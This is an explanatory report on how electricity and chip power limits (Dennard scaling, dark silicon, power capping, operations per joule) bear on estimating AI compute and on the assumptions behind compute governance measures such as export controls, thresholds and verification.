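# How power limits shape where AI compute is deployed, and what that means for compute governance

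## What compute governance assumes about power and processors

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or allocating the chips and computation it uses. The chips run in data centres that need electricity, so an outsider's first clue to a developer's computing capacity is often a figure in megawatts from a grid application, a permit or a company announcement. Power also limits the chips themselves. Until about 2005, engineers could shrink transistors without increasing the power drawn per unit of chip area, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Since this pattern broke down, electricity and heat have constrained how much computation a chip, a rack or a building can deliver.

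An official who learns that a company is building a 100 MW data centre can put a rough ceiling on the computation the site can perform, and from that work out how long a training run of a given size would take. She cannot infer from the site's power capacity whether anyone will train a model there, or who would do it.

### From megawatts to operations

A watt measures the rate at which equipment uses energy, and a watt-hour is the amount used at one watt for an hour. A 100 MW site running at full capacity for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average American household at about 29,000 watt-hours a day, so the site would use as much as about 83,000 homes. In practice it would use less, because large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, owing to idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch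 AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of them. The official should also ask whether the figure covers the whole facility or only the computing equipment inside it, since the whole facility needs 20–50% more power, mostly for cooling.

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs each second. Writers have used "FLOPs" for both, which a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, advises against. The difference matters legally because a rule can apply to the total operations used to train a model or to the speed of the machine that could train it.

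The relevant processors are accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their speeds differ considerably, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates this by dividing a site's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second. (Eight-bit numbers are a compact format that, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use.) ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that peak operations per second are not a complete measure of performance.

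Epoch AI estimated that in March 2026 the operating part of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas had 288 MW of total power, including 206 MW for computing equipment, and about 255,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 100 MW of total power supports about 88,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of 1.75 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

No site sustains its theoretical peak, because accelerators wait for data from memory and storage and for results from one another over the network. In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Maryam Cope compares them to factory machines that stand idle when the conveyor belt slows. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that goes into useful operations. At 40% utilisation, a figure chosen for illustration, the 100 MW site performs 7 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It would take about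 17 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which Ostrovsky gives as the rough scale of a recent frontier training run. A 10 MW site with the same chips would take five and a half months.

Some training runs are larger. The notes to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on some 100,000 H100-equivalents. Our official's site could repeat that run in about twelve weeks, so she can be fairly confident that 100 MW is enough to train a leading model of mid-2025.

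Her estimate is loose because newer chips do more computation per watt. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* imply that each megawatt of power for computing at Google's Omaha data centre now supports about 840 H100-equivalents, and its projections imply nearly 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028. A megawatt figure without a date and chip type therefore leaves computing capacity uncertain by a factor of two or three. The largest sites are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the site with the most computing capacity in August 2024 held about 80,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the 100 MW site in this example, and that the present leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million on 1,246 MW of power for computing.

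### Training a model and running it

Training is the process in which a model learns patterns from data. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. A training run takes far more computation than a single reply. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot's reply at roughly 100 trillion operations, or 10¹⁴, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes as much computation as a trillion replies. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so a thousand replies to each of them would take about as much computation as that training run.

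Inference can thus take most of the world's AI hardware even though no single reply needs much of it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it already did. Their evidence, which was thin and is now old, was that Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 to inference and Amazon's cloud division estimated 90% for its own workload. Developers also spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. Ostrovsky reports estimates that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of spending on research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

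A building's capacity in megawatts therefore doesn't show whether its accelerators are training a new model, testing ideas for one or answering queries from the public. It can be just as hard to tell who is using them. Epoch AI names an AI developer as the user of 71 of the 96 sites in one version of its database, and marks some of those entries as speculative. Developers rent capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

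Most proposals nevertheless concentrate on training. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. First, a single copy of a trained model may run on only a few dozen chips, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them to another computer, so a regulator is unlikely to find every deployment. Second, some models could do great harm even with little use, for example by helping one user design a pathogen. They expect rules on deployment as well, but doubt that these would be enough to address the most severe risks without some oversight of development.

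### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues set out the full case for governing AI through hardware in a 2024 paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They credit Tim Hwang with an early version of the idea from 2018. They argue that compute matters because the number of operations used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and performance on the training objective had improved predictably as that number grew. They also argue that governments can regulate compute because of four properties.

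They argue that compute is *detectable* because training and serving advanced models at scale takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. When they wrote, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes much the same bottlenecks two years later and adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, which only three firms make.

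The authors rate compute high on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and skilled people less highly. For example, once someone publishes an algorithm or leaks a set of weights, others can copy it at almost no cost, while a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to the next. They also say the approach could fail or do damage, because better algorithms and chips lower the cost of a given capability, some dangerous models need little compute, and monitoring can threaten privacy or concentrate power. The nineteen authors disagree about which measures, if any, are desirable.

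Governments and researchers have built three kinds of measure on these properties:

- Export controls keep advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, from particular countries, as the United States began to do to China with its rules of October 2022.
- Legal thresholds attach a duty to models or machines above a set quantity of operations or processing speed; President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both.
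- Verification lets outsiders check what a developer does with its chips, for example by the method of Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, who look for the rhythm of a training run in a facility's electricity use.

### Five working assumptions

Much of this literature takes certain facts about hardware for granted. For example, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposals implicitly rely on a regulator's ability to tell when developers are using compute for training. The five assumptions below, about power and processors, are a reconstruction of what must be at least roughly true for the measures to work as intended. No single author lists them, and few would defend all of them without qualification.

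1. Large training runs need large sites. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and Sastry and colleagues explain that operators usually keep them in one place to reduce the cost of that communication. If so, a regulator who watches the large sites will see every run that matters. The authors concede in a footnote that training across many data centres would undermine detectability if it became practical. In its overview of AI data centres Epoch AI gave single-site training as its best guess for the following two years, while stressing that developers might choose otherwise.

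2. Large sites are visible. An AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies sites by that equipment together with rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. How large a site must be before the assumption applies is a matter of some importance, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW, which is why a 10 MW site makes a useful companion to the 100 MW one.

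3. Chip counts reveal usable compute. Export controls, chip registries and national comparisons all treat a stock of accelerators as a stock of computing capacity. Analysts reason in the other direction too: where nobody has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI infers it from the site's power. Both inferences suppose that the owner can power, cool and supply data to the chips it has. They also suppose that the peak speed on a data sheet is a fair guide to what a chip can sustain, given that heat may force part of its circuitry to stay switched off (engineers call this part dark silicon).

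4. Chips, not power, are the scarce input. A country that cannot buy accelerators gains little from spare electricity, on this view, and so withholding the accelerators holds back its AI. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, argues along these lines for keeping American controls, on the ground that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output of AI chips by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. CSIS published the opposite diagnosis for the United States, where Cope holds that electricity has replaced chips as the limit on how fast companies can bring new computing capacity into use.

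5. Compute stays under the jurisdiction where it stands. A government can inspect a building on its own soil and can order its operator to report or to stop. Lawyers call the basis for this the territorial principle, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) describes it as a common ground for claims over data centres. Chips do not have to move for their use to cross a border, however. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, since many systems are open to remote customers through cloud services. The 100 MW site might stand in one country, belong to a company with headquarters in a second and hold the data of users in a third, and all three governments could claim authority over it.

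## Working out how much of a chip can run at once

The official with the 100 MW site estimated its capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed. This method is reliable only if each chip can use all of its arithmetic circuits at once. A short formula roughly estimates how many circuits a chip's power supply and cooling can support at once.

A processor computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch moves a little electric charge. Atienza, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management*, divide a chip's power into the part that goes into switching and the part that leaks away:

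P = αCV²f + I_leak V

C is the capacitance of the circuits, meaning the charge they hold for each volt across them, and V is the supply voltage. Charging and discharging the circuits once uses CV² of energy, which ends up as heat. The clock frequency f is the number of cycles per second, and the activity factor α is the average share of the capacitance that switches in a cycle. The leakage current I_leak flows through transistors even when they are off.

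Voltage matters most because the first term depends on its square, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Atienza and colleagues therefore treat switching power as roughly proportional to the cube of the voltage. Lowering voltage and clock together by 10% saves about 27% of the switching power. Power capping, in which an operator holds a chip below its rated wattage, relies on the same relationship.

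### What happens when transistors shrink

Dennard scaling is named after Robert Dennard, who described it with his colleagues in 1974. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by a factor k. The industry usually uses k = 1.4, which shortens each side by about 30% and fits twice as many transistors in the same area.

The capacitance of each transistor falls by a factor of k, because its area shrinks by k² while its insulating layer becomes k times thinner. Engineers also lower the voltage by a factor of k, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. The transistor can then switch k times faster. Its power changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k², and since k² times as many transistors fit on the chip, the power per unit of area stays the same. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) summarizes one generation of this scaling as twice as many transistors,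 running 43% faster, for the same total power.

Suppose the voltage cannot fall. The next generation of a 100 W chip has twice as many transistors, each with 1/k of the old capacitance. At the same clock speed, the whole chip would draw k times as much power, or 140 W, so only 1/k of it can run within the original 100 W. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016) describe this case in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*. If the designer also raises the clock speed by a factor of k, as the smaller transistors allow, the whole chip would draw about 200 W, and the usable share falls to 1/k². Leaving leakage aside, the three cases compare as follows.

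| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock fixed | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | k² | k² | k² |
| Capacitance of each | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Power with everything running | 1 | k | k² |
| Share that can run at the old power | all | 1/k | 1/k² |
| That share after two generations, k = 1.4 | all | 51% | 26% |
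| Computation per second at the old power | k³ | k | k |

The bottom row matters most for estimating compute. With the voltage fixed, the usable share of the chip depends heavily on the clock speed, but total computation grows by a factor of k either way. This is because the energy per switch has fallen by a factor of k while the power budget has stayed the same.

*Is Dark Silicon Useful?* (Taylor, 2012), a set of slides for two engineering meetings, gives the example of a chip with four cores (complete processors on one piece of silicon) running at 1.8 GHz. Two generations later, a chip has room for 16 cores. With the same power budget as before, the designer can run four cores at 3.6 GHz and leave 12 off, run eight at 1.8 GHz and leave eight off, or run all 16 at 0.9 GHz. Taylor wrote "GPUs of future?" beside the third option. All three options give the same number of core-cycles per second.

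### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor begins to conduct when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and the supply voltage has to be well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly. *Conservation Cores* (Venkatesh, Sampson and colleagues, 2010) gives about three times the threshold as a typical supply voltage. So engineers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too, and then the transistor no longer turns off properly.

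The leakage grows exponentially. Taylor gives the physical limit for an ordinary silicon transistor as 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current, which means that lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten even in an ideal device. For decades this did not matter, since leakage started from almost nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues place the change between the 130 nm and 90 nm generations. (Manufacturers name generations by a nominal length in nanometres, and smaller means newer.)

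Electrical noise is another obstacle, because a low supply voltage leaves little margin for dips. Pedram and colleagues note that many processors already have so little margin that they must slow their clocks when they detect a small glitch in the supply.

The voltage may not have stopped falling as completely as the textbook account suggests. Pedram and colleagues write that voltage scaling had "essentially stopped" by the mid-2000s, while González reports a fall of about 15% per generation, half of what Dennard's recipe required. His figure may well include earlier years, when voltage fell faster. The difference matters because if the voltage falls by 15% and the clock speed stays the same, the power of a full chip is multiplied by 2 × 0.7 × 0.85², or about 1, and no part of it has to be switched off.

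By then processors were already hot. Designers had raised clock speeds faster than shrinking transistors alone would have allowed, and González finds that microprocessor power grew about a hundredfold over the 1980s and 1990s. Some chips of the early 1990s gave off more heat per unit of area than a kitchen hot plate's coil, and silicon has to stay below roughly 100 °C. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Intel and its competitors began putting several slower cores on each chip.

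### The forecasts of 2010 to 2012

Adding cores to a chip helped only while there was enough power to run them. In MIRI's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), the computer architect counts silicon as *dark* only if it has to be off at all times. *Dim silicon* is circuitry that designers slow down to save power. Atienza and colleagues, however, count slowed cores as dark too, which makes a forecast of dark silicon much easier to fulfil. According to UW ECE's *Dark Silicon*, a University of Washington page on Taylor's research, Mike Muller of the chip designer ARM coined the term "dark silicon" after that research had contributed to a 2008 industry report.

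Venkatesh, Taylor and colleagues called the limit the "utilisation wall". Utilisation here means the share of the chip that can run at full speed, which is different from the 40% utilisation assumed for the 100 MW site. They used commercial design software to lay out a 300 mm² chip filled with 64-bit adders, with a power budget of 80 W. In a 90 nm process the full chip would have drawn 455 W, so only 17.6% of it could run at once. At 45 nm it would have drawn 1,225 W, which reduced the share to 6.5%. Based on industry projections, the share at 32 nm would be 3.3%.

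These figures are alarming partly because every adder in the test works on every cycle at the highest speed the process allows, which rises from 2.1 GHz at 90 nm to 5.2 GHz at 45 nm. If the newer adders ran at 2.1 GHz, their power would fall proportionally to about 495 W, and 16% of the chip could run. So nearly all of the drop came from increases in clock speed that manufacturers had by then stopped pursuing.

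Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, took on a more practical question, namely how fast the best possible multicore chip could run real programs up to 2024. They linked three models:

- The device model set how each new generation changes a core. In the optimistic version, from the semiconductor industry's ITRS roadmap, clocks rise by 31% and power per core falls by 35%. In the conservative version the figures are 6% and 23%.
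- The core model gave the best performance available for a given area and power. They collected data on 152 real processors and fitted the limits to Intel and AMD designs at 45 nm.
- The chip model filled a fixed budget of 111 mm² and 125 W, equal to the four cores of an Intel Nehalem processor without its larger caches. They added cores until they ran out of area or power, or until doubling the number of cores gained less than 10% in speed.

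Any area not filled by cores counted as dark. On the roadmap's assumptions, 21% of the chip was dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. Across twelve parallel programs from the PARSEC research suite, the average speed-up over five generations was 7.9 times, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled each generation. On the conservative assumptions, it was 3.7 times. Chips built like GPUs, with many small cores, did worse than chips built like ordinary CPUs. Dark silicon came to dominate the GPU-like chips at 22 nm and the CPU-like chips at 11 nm.

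That last result looks strange now that GPUs do most of the world's AI computation. The main objection came from Lu (2017) of the AI company NovuMind, who argued in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* that the paper had confused a physical limit in semiconductors with Amdahl's law and had declared parallelism dead too early.

Amdahl's law gives a program's speed-up when only part of it can be divided among cores. If that part is a share f of the program and there are N cores, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/N). A program that is 95% parallel runs about 15 times faster on 64 cores, and at most 20 times faster on any number of cores. In the 2011 model, the dark part of a chip includes space left empty because extra cores would gain almost nothing, even if there is power to spare.

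Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the limits set by power and by parallelism separately. With power as the only limit and the programs made 99% parallel, most programs reached a speed-up of only about 15, so power was a constraint. When they raised the power budget to 500 W, which they treated as practically unlimited, eight of the twelve programs still gained no more than tenfold. They named limited parallelism as the primary cause of dark silicon for those eight. They also tried ray tracing, a graphics task that splits easily into parallel work, and found that the best chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and was only 8% dark.

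Lu is therefore right about the headline figure. "More than half dark" describes a chip running ordinary parallel software of about 2010, and it says little about a workload with as much parallelism as graphics. Lu also accepts the power limit itself, and his own estimate that half of the cores can run after two generations agrees with the constant-clock case in the table. (His quarter after the third is too gloomy on that reckoning, since 1/k³ is 36%.)

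Others thought dark silicon was a design mistake. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar argued this in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011), within months of the forecast. But pessimistic forecasts continued for some years. In 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* predicted that the utilisation wall would soon leave 99% of the chip dark. The same year, ARM engineer Greg Yeric cited projections that about a third of the chip would be dark at the 20 nm generation, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Is Dark Silicon Wasted Silicon?*

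Manufacturers avoided the worst of this mainly by holding clock speeds down. The 99% figure follows from the 1/k² column of the table, but nobody built chips that way. The multicore era also continued past 2014, around when Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had warned it might end. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) reports CPUs with dozens of cores on the market. But that is roughly what the 2011 model had proposed, as its best CPU-like designs typically had fewer than 64 cores.

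The dark share is hard to check against real products, because designers who foresee a power limit build a different chip instead of building the one in the model and switching half of it off.

### Four ways to use transistors that cannot all run

Taylor sorted the possible responses into four categories, which he called the four horsemen of the dark silicon apocalypse. He expected the eventual response to combine all four.

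Taylor doubted that many firms would respond by building smaller chips, because the savings shrink with each generation while packaging and testing cost the same, and because a competitor who finds a use for the extra area will have the better product. He also worried that a smaller chip would concentrate the same heat in less area. Pedram and colleagues disagree about heat, arguing that heat pipes cope well with a small hot chip and that the difficulty is getting heat out of the whole system, whose size does not change.

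Dimming keeps more of the chip in use at lower power. A designer can run many cores slowly, or let a chip exceed its sustainable power for short periods while it is still cool. Taylor's example of the second approach is a 2012 phone processor that could run at full speed for at most ten seconds. The most extreme form of dimming runs transistors close to their threshold voltage. Each core then loses proportionally more speed than it saves in energy, and the designer makes up the loss with a large number of cores. This suits only work that divides well among cores, because Amdahl's law limits the speedup on everything else.

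Specialisation means filling the chip with circuits that each do one job efficiently, and switching on only those in use. The savings can be large because a general-purpose processor uses much of its energy on overheads. In the simple processor Taylor used for comparison, fetching and decoding instructions used 42% of the energy, and the circuits that did the actual work used 38%. His group's specialised circuits cut the energy used by an average instruction from 91 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 8. Hardavellas (2012) cites an energy gap of 157 to 707 times between multicore processors and custom hardware.

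Whole programs gain much less. The circuits that Venkatesh and colleagues designed were up to 16 times as energy-efficient on the functions they replaced, but at most 2.1 times as efficient on a complete application. Pedram and colleagues attribute the limit to memory. In 45 nm circuits, a 16-bit multiplication took 0.62 picojoules, while fetching one number from off-chip main memory took 640 picojoules, about a thousand times as much. Memory accounts for more than half of a typical system's power, so even an arithmetic circuit that used no power could not halve the total unless the program also fetched less data from memory.

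Taylor called the last response, the hope that a new kind of switch will escape the 60-millivolt limit, *deus ex machina*, after the stage device that rescues a hopeless plot. He listed tiny mechanical relays and transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, but judged that none was ready. He thought redesigned silicon transistors such as the FinFET, whose gate wraps around a raised fin, gave a one-time improvement but did not solve the leakage problem. Pedram and colleagues added in 2016 that any replacement would need about a decade to reach mass production.

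### What AI accelerators do with their power

AI accelerators combine specialisation with dimming, and their makers have also raised the power budget that the forecasters assumed would stay fixed. The combination works because training and running neural networks is largely matrix multiplication, which suits specialised circuits unusually well.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers, so a chip can use each number many times after fetching it. Pedram and colleagues explain that if the chip works on blocks of b × b numbers that fit in its own memory, it needs only about one fetch from main memory for every b operations. With blocks of 1,000 × 1,000 and their 45 nm figures, the fetches use 0.64 picojoules per operation, about the same as a multiplication, whereas without blocking they would use hundreds of picojoules per operation.

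Google's TPU takes specialisation furthest. Lu describes its core as a systolic array, a grid of cells that do little except multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours in step. The cells need almost none of a full processor core's instruction-handling circuitry, so more arithmetic units fit on each square millimetre. A GPU is more flexible. Its cores are simplified, and groups of them share instruction-handling circuitry. It keeps a very large number of tasks in progress and switches between them, so it can keep working while some tasks wait for memory.

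Both designs work well at moderate clock speeds, because matrix arithmetic divides so easily among units that a designer loses little by choosing many slow units over a few fast ones. Under the cube law, the slow units also use less power for the same throughput. Taylor marked this option with a question about the GPUs of the future.

The power budget has also grown. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues held GPU power constant in their 2011 model, but noted that the power of real GPUs was creeping upwards. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the Nvidia H100 a peak of 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt. Since the chip's 16-bit peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit peak, its rated power must be about 700 W. That is more than five times the 130 W rating of the Nehalem processor behind the 2011 budget, and well above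 the 500 W that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues regarded as practically unlimited. This rating, called thermal design power, is the sustained wattage that a chip's cooling is designed to remove, so it can keep rising only as long as the rack can carry the heat away. Packaging makes this harder because, as Atienza and colleagues point out, manufacturers now set several pieces of silicon side by side or stack them, which concentrates the heat in a smaller volume.

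The term "dark silicon", in its strict sense, describes a current accelerator rather poorly. During a large matrix multiplication, most of the relevant arithmetic units can work together, and the idle circuits are mostly ones the job does not need, such as those for other number formats. The term fits well in the looser sense of Atienza and colleagues, because power still determines how fast all those units can run.

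The peak on a data sheet is based on the number of arithmetic units and a clock speed that the manufacturer chose with the power limit in mind, so the official should not halve her count of H100-equivalents to allow for dark silicon. She should still expect some loss, because a demanding workload can push a chip to its power limit and force the clock below the speed that the peak assumes.

### Operations per joule

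When power is the limit, the most useful measure of progress is the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy. A watt is one joule per second, so the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt are also 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. Meta's MTIA, an accelerator the company designed for its own use, reached 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule in 2024.

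Epoch AI found in that study that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. Its page *AI energy use*, updated in September 2026, still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. In the table above, shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage improves efficiency by a factor of 1.4 per generation, and Dennard's full recipe would improve it by about 2.7. If a generation takes two years, the efficiency of accelerators has improved by a factor of about 2 per generation. Smaller transistors alone cannot explain that unless the voltage is still falling somewhat, so better design has probably supplied much of the rest. It is hard to say whether design can keep doing so, since a designer can remove a given overhead only once.

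If leading chips become 40% more efficient each year, an owner who refitted the 100 MW site with them after two years would get about twice the computation from the same electricity, and the 17-day training run would take between eight and nine days. Developers' electricity use is still growing despite these gains. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the average chip becomes more efficient at the same rate as the leading ones, the power needed to run each quarter's new chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The largest sites are growing faster still, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

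## Setting the power limit of an AI processor

An AI processor's clock speed changes constantly while it works. Nvidia's H200, for example, can run at 345 to 1,980 MHz. The speed depends on the job, the temperature and a power limit that the operator can lower. An operator with a fixed number of megawatts can therefore choose between fewer chips at full power and more chips at reduced power.

### How a chip stays within its limit

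Sensors on the chip measure power and temperature, and a controller compares the readings with set limits. If the chip draws too much power, the controller lowers the clock speed and voltage together, then raises them again when the readings are far enough below the limits. This is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (Atienza et al.). The controller can also stop the clock in idle circuits, which saves the power they would use for switching, or disconnect them from the supply, which also stops leakage but makes them slower to restart.

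Temperature has a separate limit, because overheating can permanently damage silicon. *DarkGates* (Haj Yahya, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel's desktop processors slow down when they get too hot, which is called thermal throttling, and shut off if that fails. It also notes that thermal design power assumes demanding but ordinary software, not a "power virus", a program that draws as much power as the circuits allow. Even a well-cooled machine therefore needs the controller.

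Operators set power caps in software. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger et al., 2026) tested caps from 200 W to 700 W on H100 and H200 chips, which have the same peak speed but different memory. The memory ran at the same clock speed under every cap, so the power reduction had to come from the arithmetic cores. The H200's faster memory drew up to about 220 W, compared with 120 W for the H100's. At the same cap, the H200 had less power left for arithmetic and multiplied matrices slightly more slowly.

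Chips can exceed very low power caps. On a job that mostly moved data, the H200 drew about 250 W under a 200 W cap, because its cores were already at their slowest clock and the memory kept drawing power. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), a study from the same German computing centre, found that AMD's MI300X did not reliably stay within caps below 400 W. An operator who plans to fill a building with heavily capped chips should first check their actual draw with a meter.

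Caps on individual chips can also waste power. If one chip in a rack draws less than its share, the other chips cannot use the remainder, so *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) recommends a single cap for the whole rack. Chips that work together may heat up unevenly, and then the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. *Lit Silicon* (2025) raised throughput by about 4%, and by up to 6% under a 550 W cap, by redistributing power within a server.

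### Why the same chip draws different power on different jobs

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decode, it then generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) finds that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while the speed of memory limits decode.

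Prefill, like training, multiplies large matrices and uses each number many times after fetching it. During decode for a single user, the chip fetches every weight of the model for each token and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition.

In a 2014 lecture, *Computing's Energy Problem*, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University made it well known among chip designers that fetching a number from memory uses far more energy than calculating with it. His figures, for 45 nm circuits, showed a thousandfold gap. Measurements by Ujeniya and colleagues allow a rough update for the H100. Its memory drew about 125 W when delivering data as fast as it could, and its rated bandwidth is 2.41 terabytes a second, which gives about 50 picojoules per byte, or 100 for a 16-bit number. At the H100's 0.7 picojoules per operation, one fetch uses as much energy as roughly 150 operations. The gap has narrowed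 probably in part because the memory now sits right beside the chip.

Jobs limited by memory draw less than the chip's full power allowance because most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle while the chip fetches numbers from memory. The H100 needed only about 350 W to reach its full memory bandwidth, while a large matrix multiplication used all 700 W. The H200, with twice the bandwidth, needed 550 W to reach its full bandwidth.

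Operators can make decode more efficient by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once so that each fetched weight serves all of them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards. As they raised the load from 1 to 16 requests a second, the cards' combined power rose from 662 W to 802 W, while output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second. The whole server's energy use per token fell by a factor of 3.2.

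### Busy time, utilisation and power draw

People often quote a single percentage for how hard a chip is working. That percentage could be the share of time the chip is busy, the share of its peak arithmetic rate that it achieves, or the share of its power limit that it draws. These figures can differ greatly.

Busy time, power draw and arithmetic utilisation can be far apart, as they were on the same server. Working on one mathematics problem at a time, it produced about 48 tokens a second. In comparable single-user work, Luo and colleagues recorded the cards as busy nearly 100% of the time during generation. Each card drew about 420 W, or 70% of its 600 W limit. But the model's 27 billion parameters require two operations each per token, or 54 billion in total, which comes to about 2.6 trillion useful operations a second across both cards. A single H100 has a peak almost 400 times as high,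 so the utilisation of peak arithmetic was a fraction of 1%.

When 16 requests arrived each second, the two cards together drew slightly less power than on the single problem but produced about 31 times as many tokens. The official therefore cannot work out utilisation from a power meter. The 40% utilisation assumed for the 100 MW site is a share of peak arithmetic speed, and she would need information about the software to check it.

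Low power draw is somewhat more informative. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) compared two recent Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, on image-recognition models. On a model made of a few large matrix multiplications, both drew at least 95% of their limits, and the B300 was 21% faster. On ConvNeXt, which consists of many small steps, the B300 drew only 36% of its limit and was 5.6 times slower than the B200. Zand and colleagues conclude that the chip was idle between steps, but they could not tell whether the delay came from launching each step or from immature software for a new chip. They measured power on only one of the eight chips, in single runs, though the gap is far too large for ordinary variation to explain.

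Training does not always draw close to the power limit either. In the same tests, training the model with large multiplications drew 92–93% of the limit, while training ResNet-50, an older image model, drew 58% on the B200 and 46% on the B300.

### Why predictable data makes a chip faster

A chip's power draw also depends on the numbers it multiplies. Multiplying matrices of identical values flips fewer bits than multiplying matrices of random values, which lowers the activity factor α in the power formula. The GPU tested in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) has 3,456 units for double-precision arithmetic, and each takes in 192 bits that may flip from one cycle to the next.

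A chip at its power limit can use this saving to run faster, because the controller can raise the clock speed. *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (2019) tested the idea on ordinary processors by giving all the numbers in a matrix the same final bits. The more bits the numbers shared, the higher the clock speed and the sooner the multiplication finished. Programmers have since found the effect on GPUs. Chillee posted a short test program in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024). Ujeniya reports in a blog post that constant matrices ran fastest and random ones slowest, and that average clock speeds followed the same order.

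If the power limit causes the effect on speed, the effect should disappear when the chip draws less power than the limit allows. An experiment by Gregersen, Patel and Choukse in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* supports this. Changing only the input data changed the GPU's power use by up to about 40%, but the running time stayed practically constant in their main tests, which used a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling.

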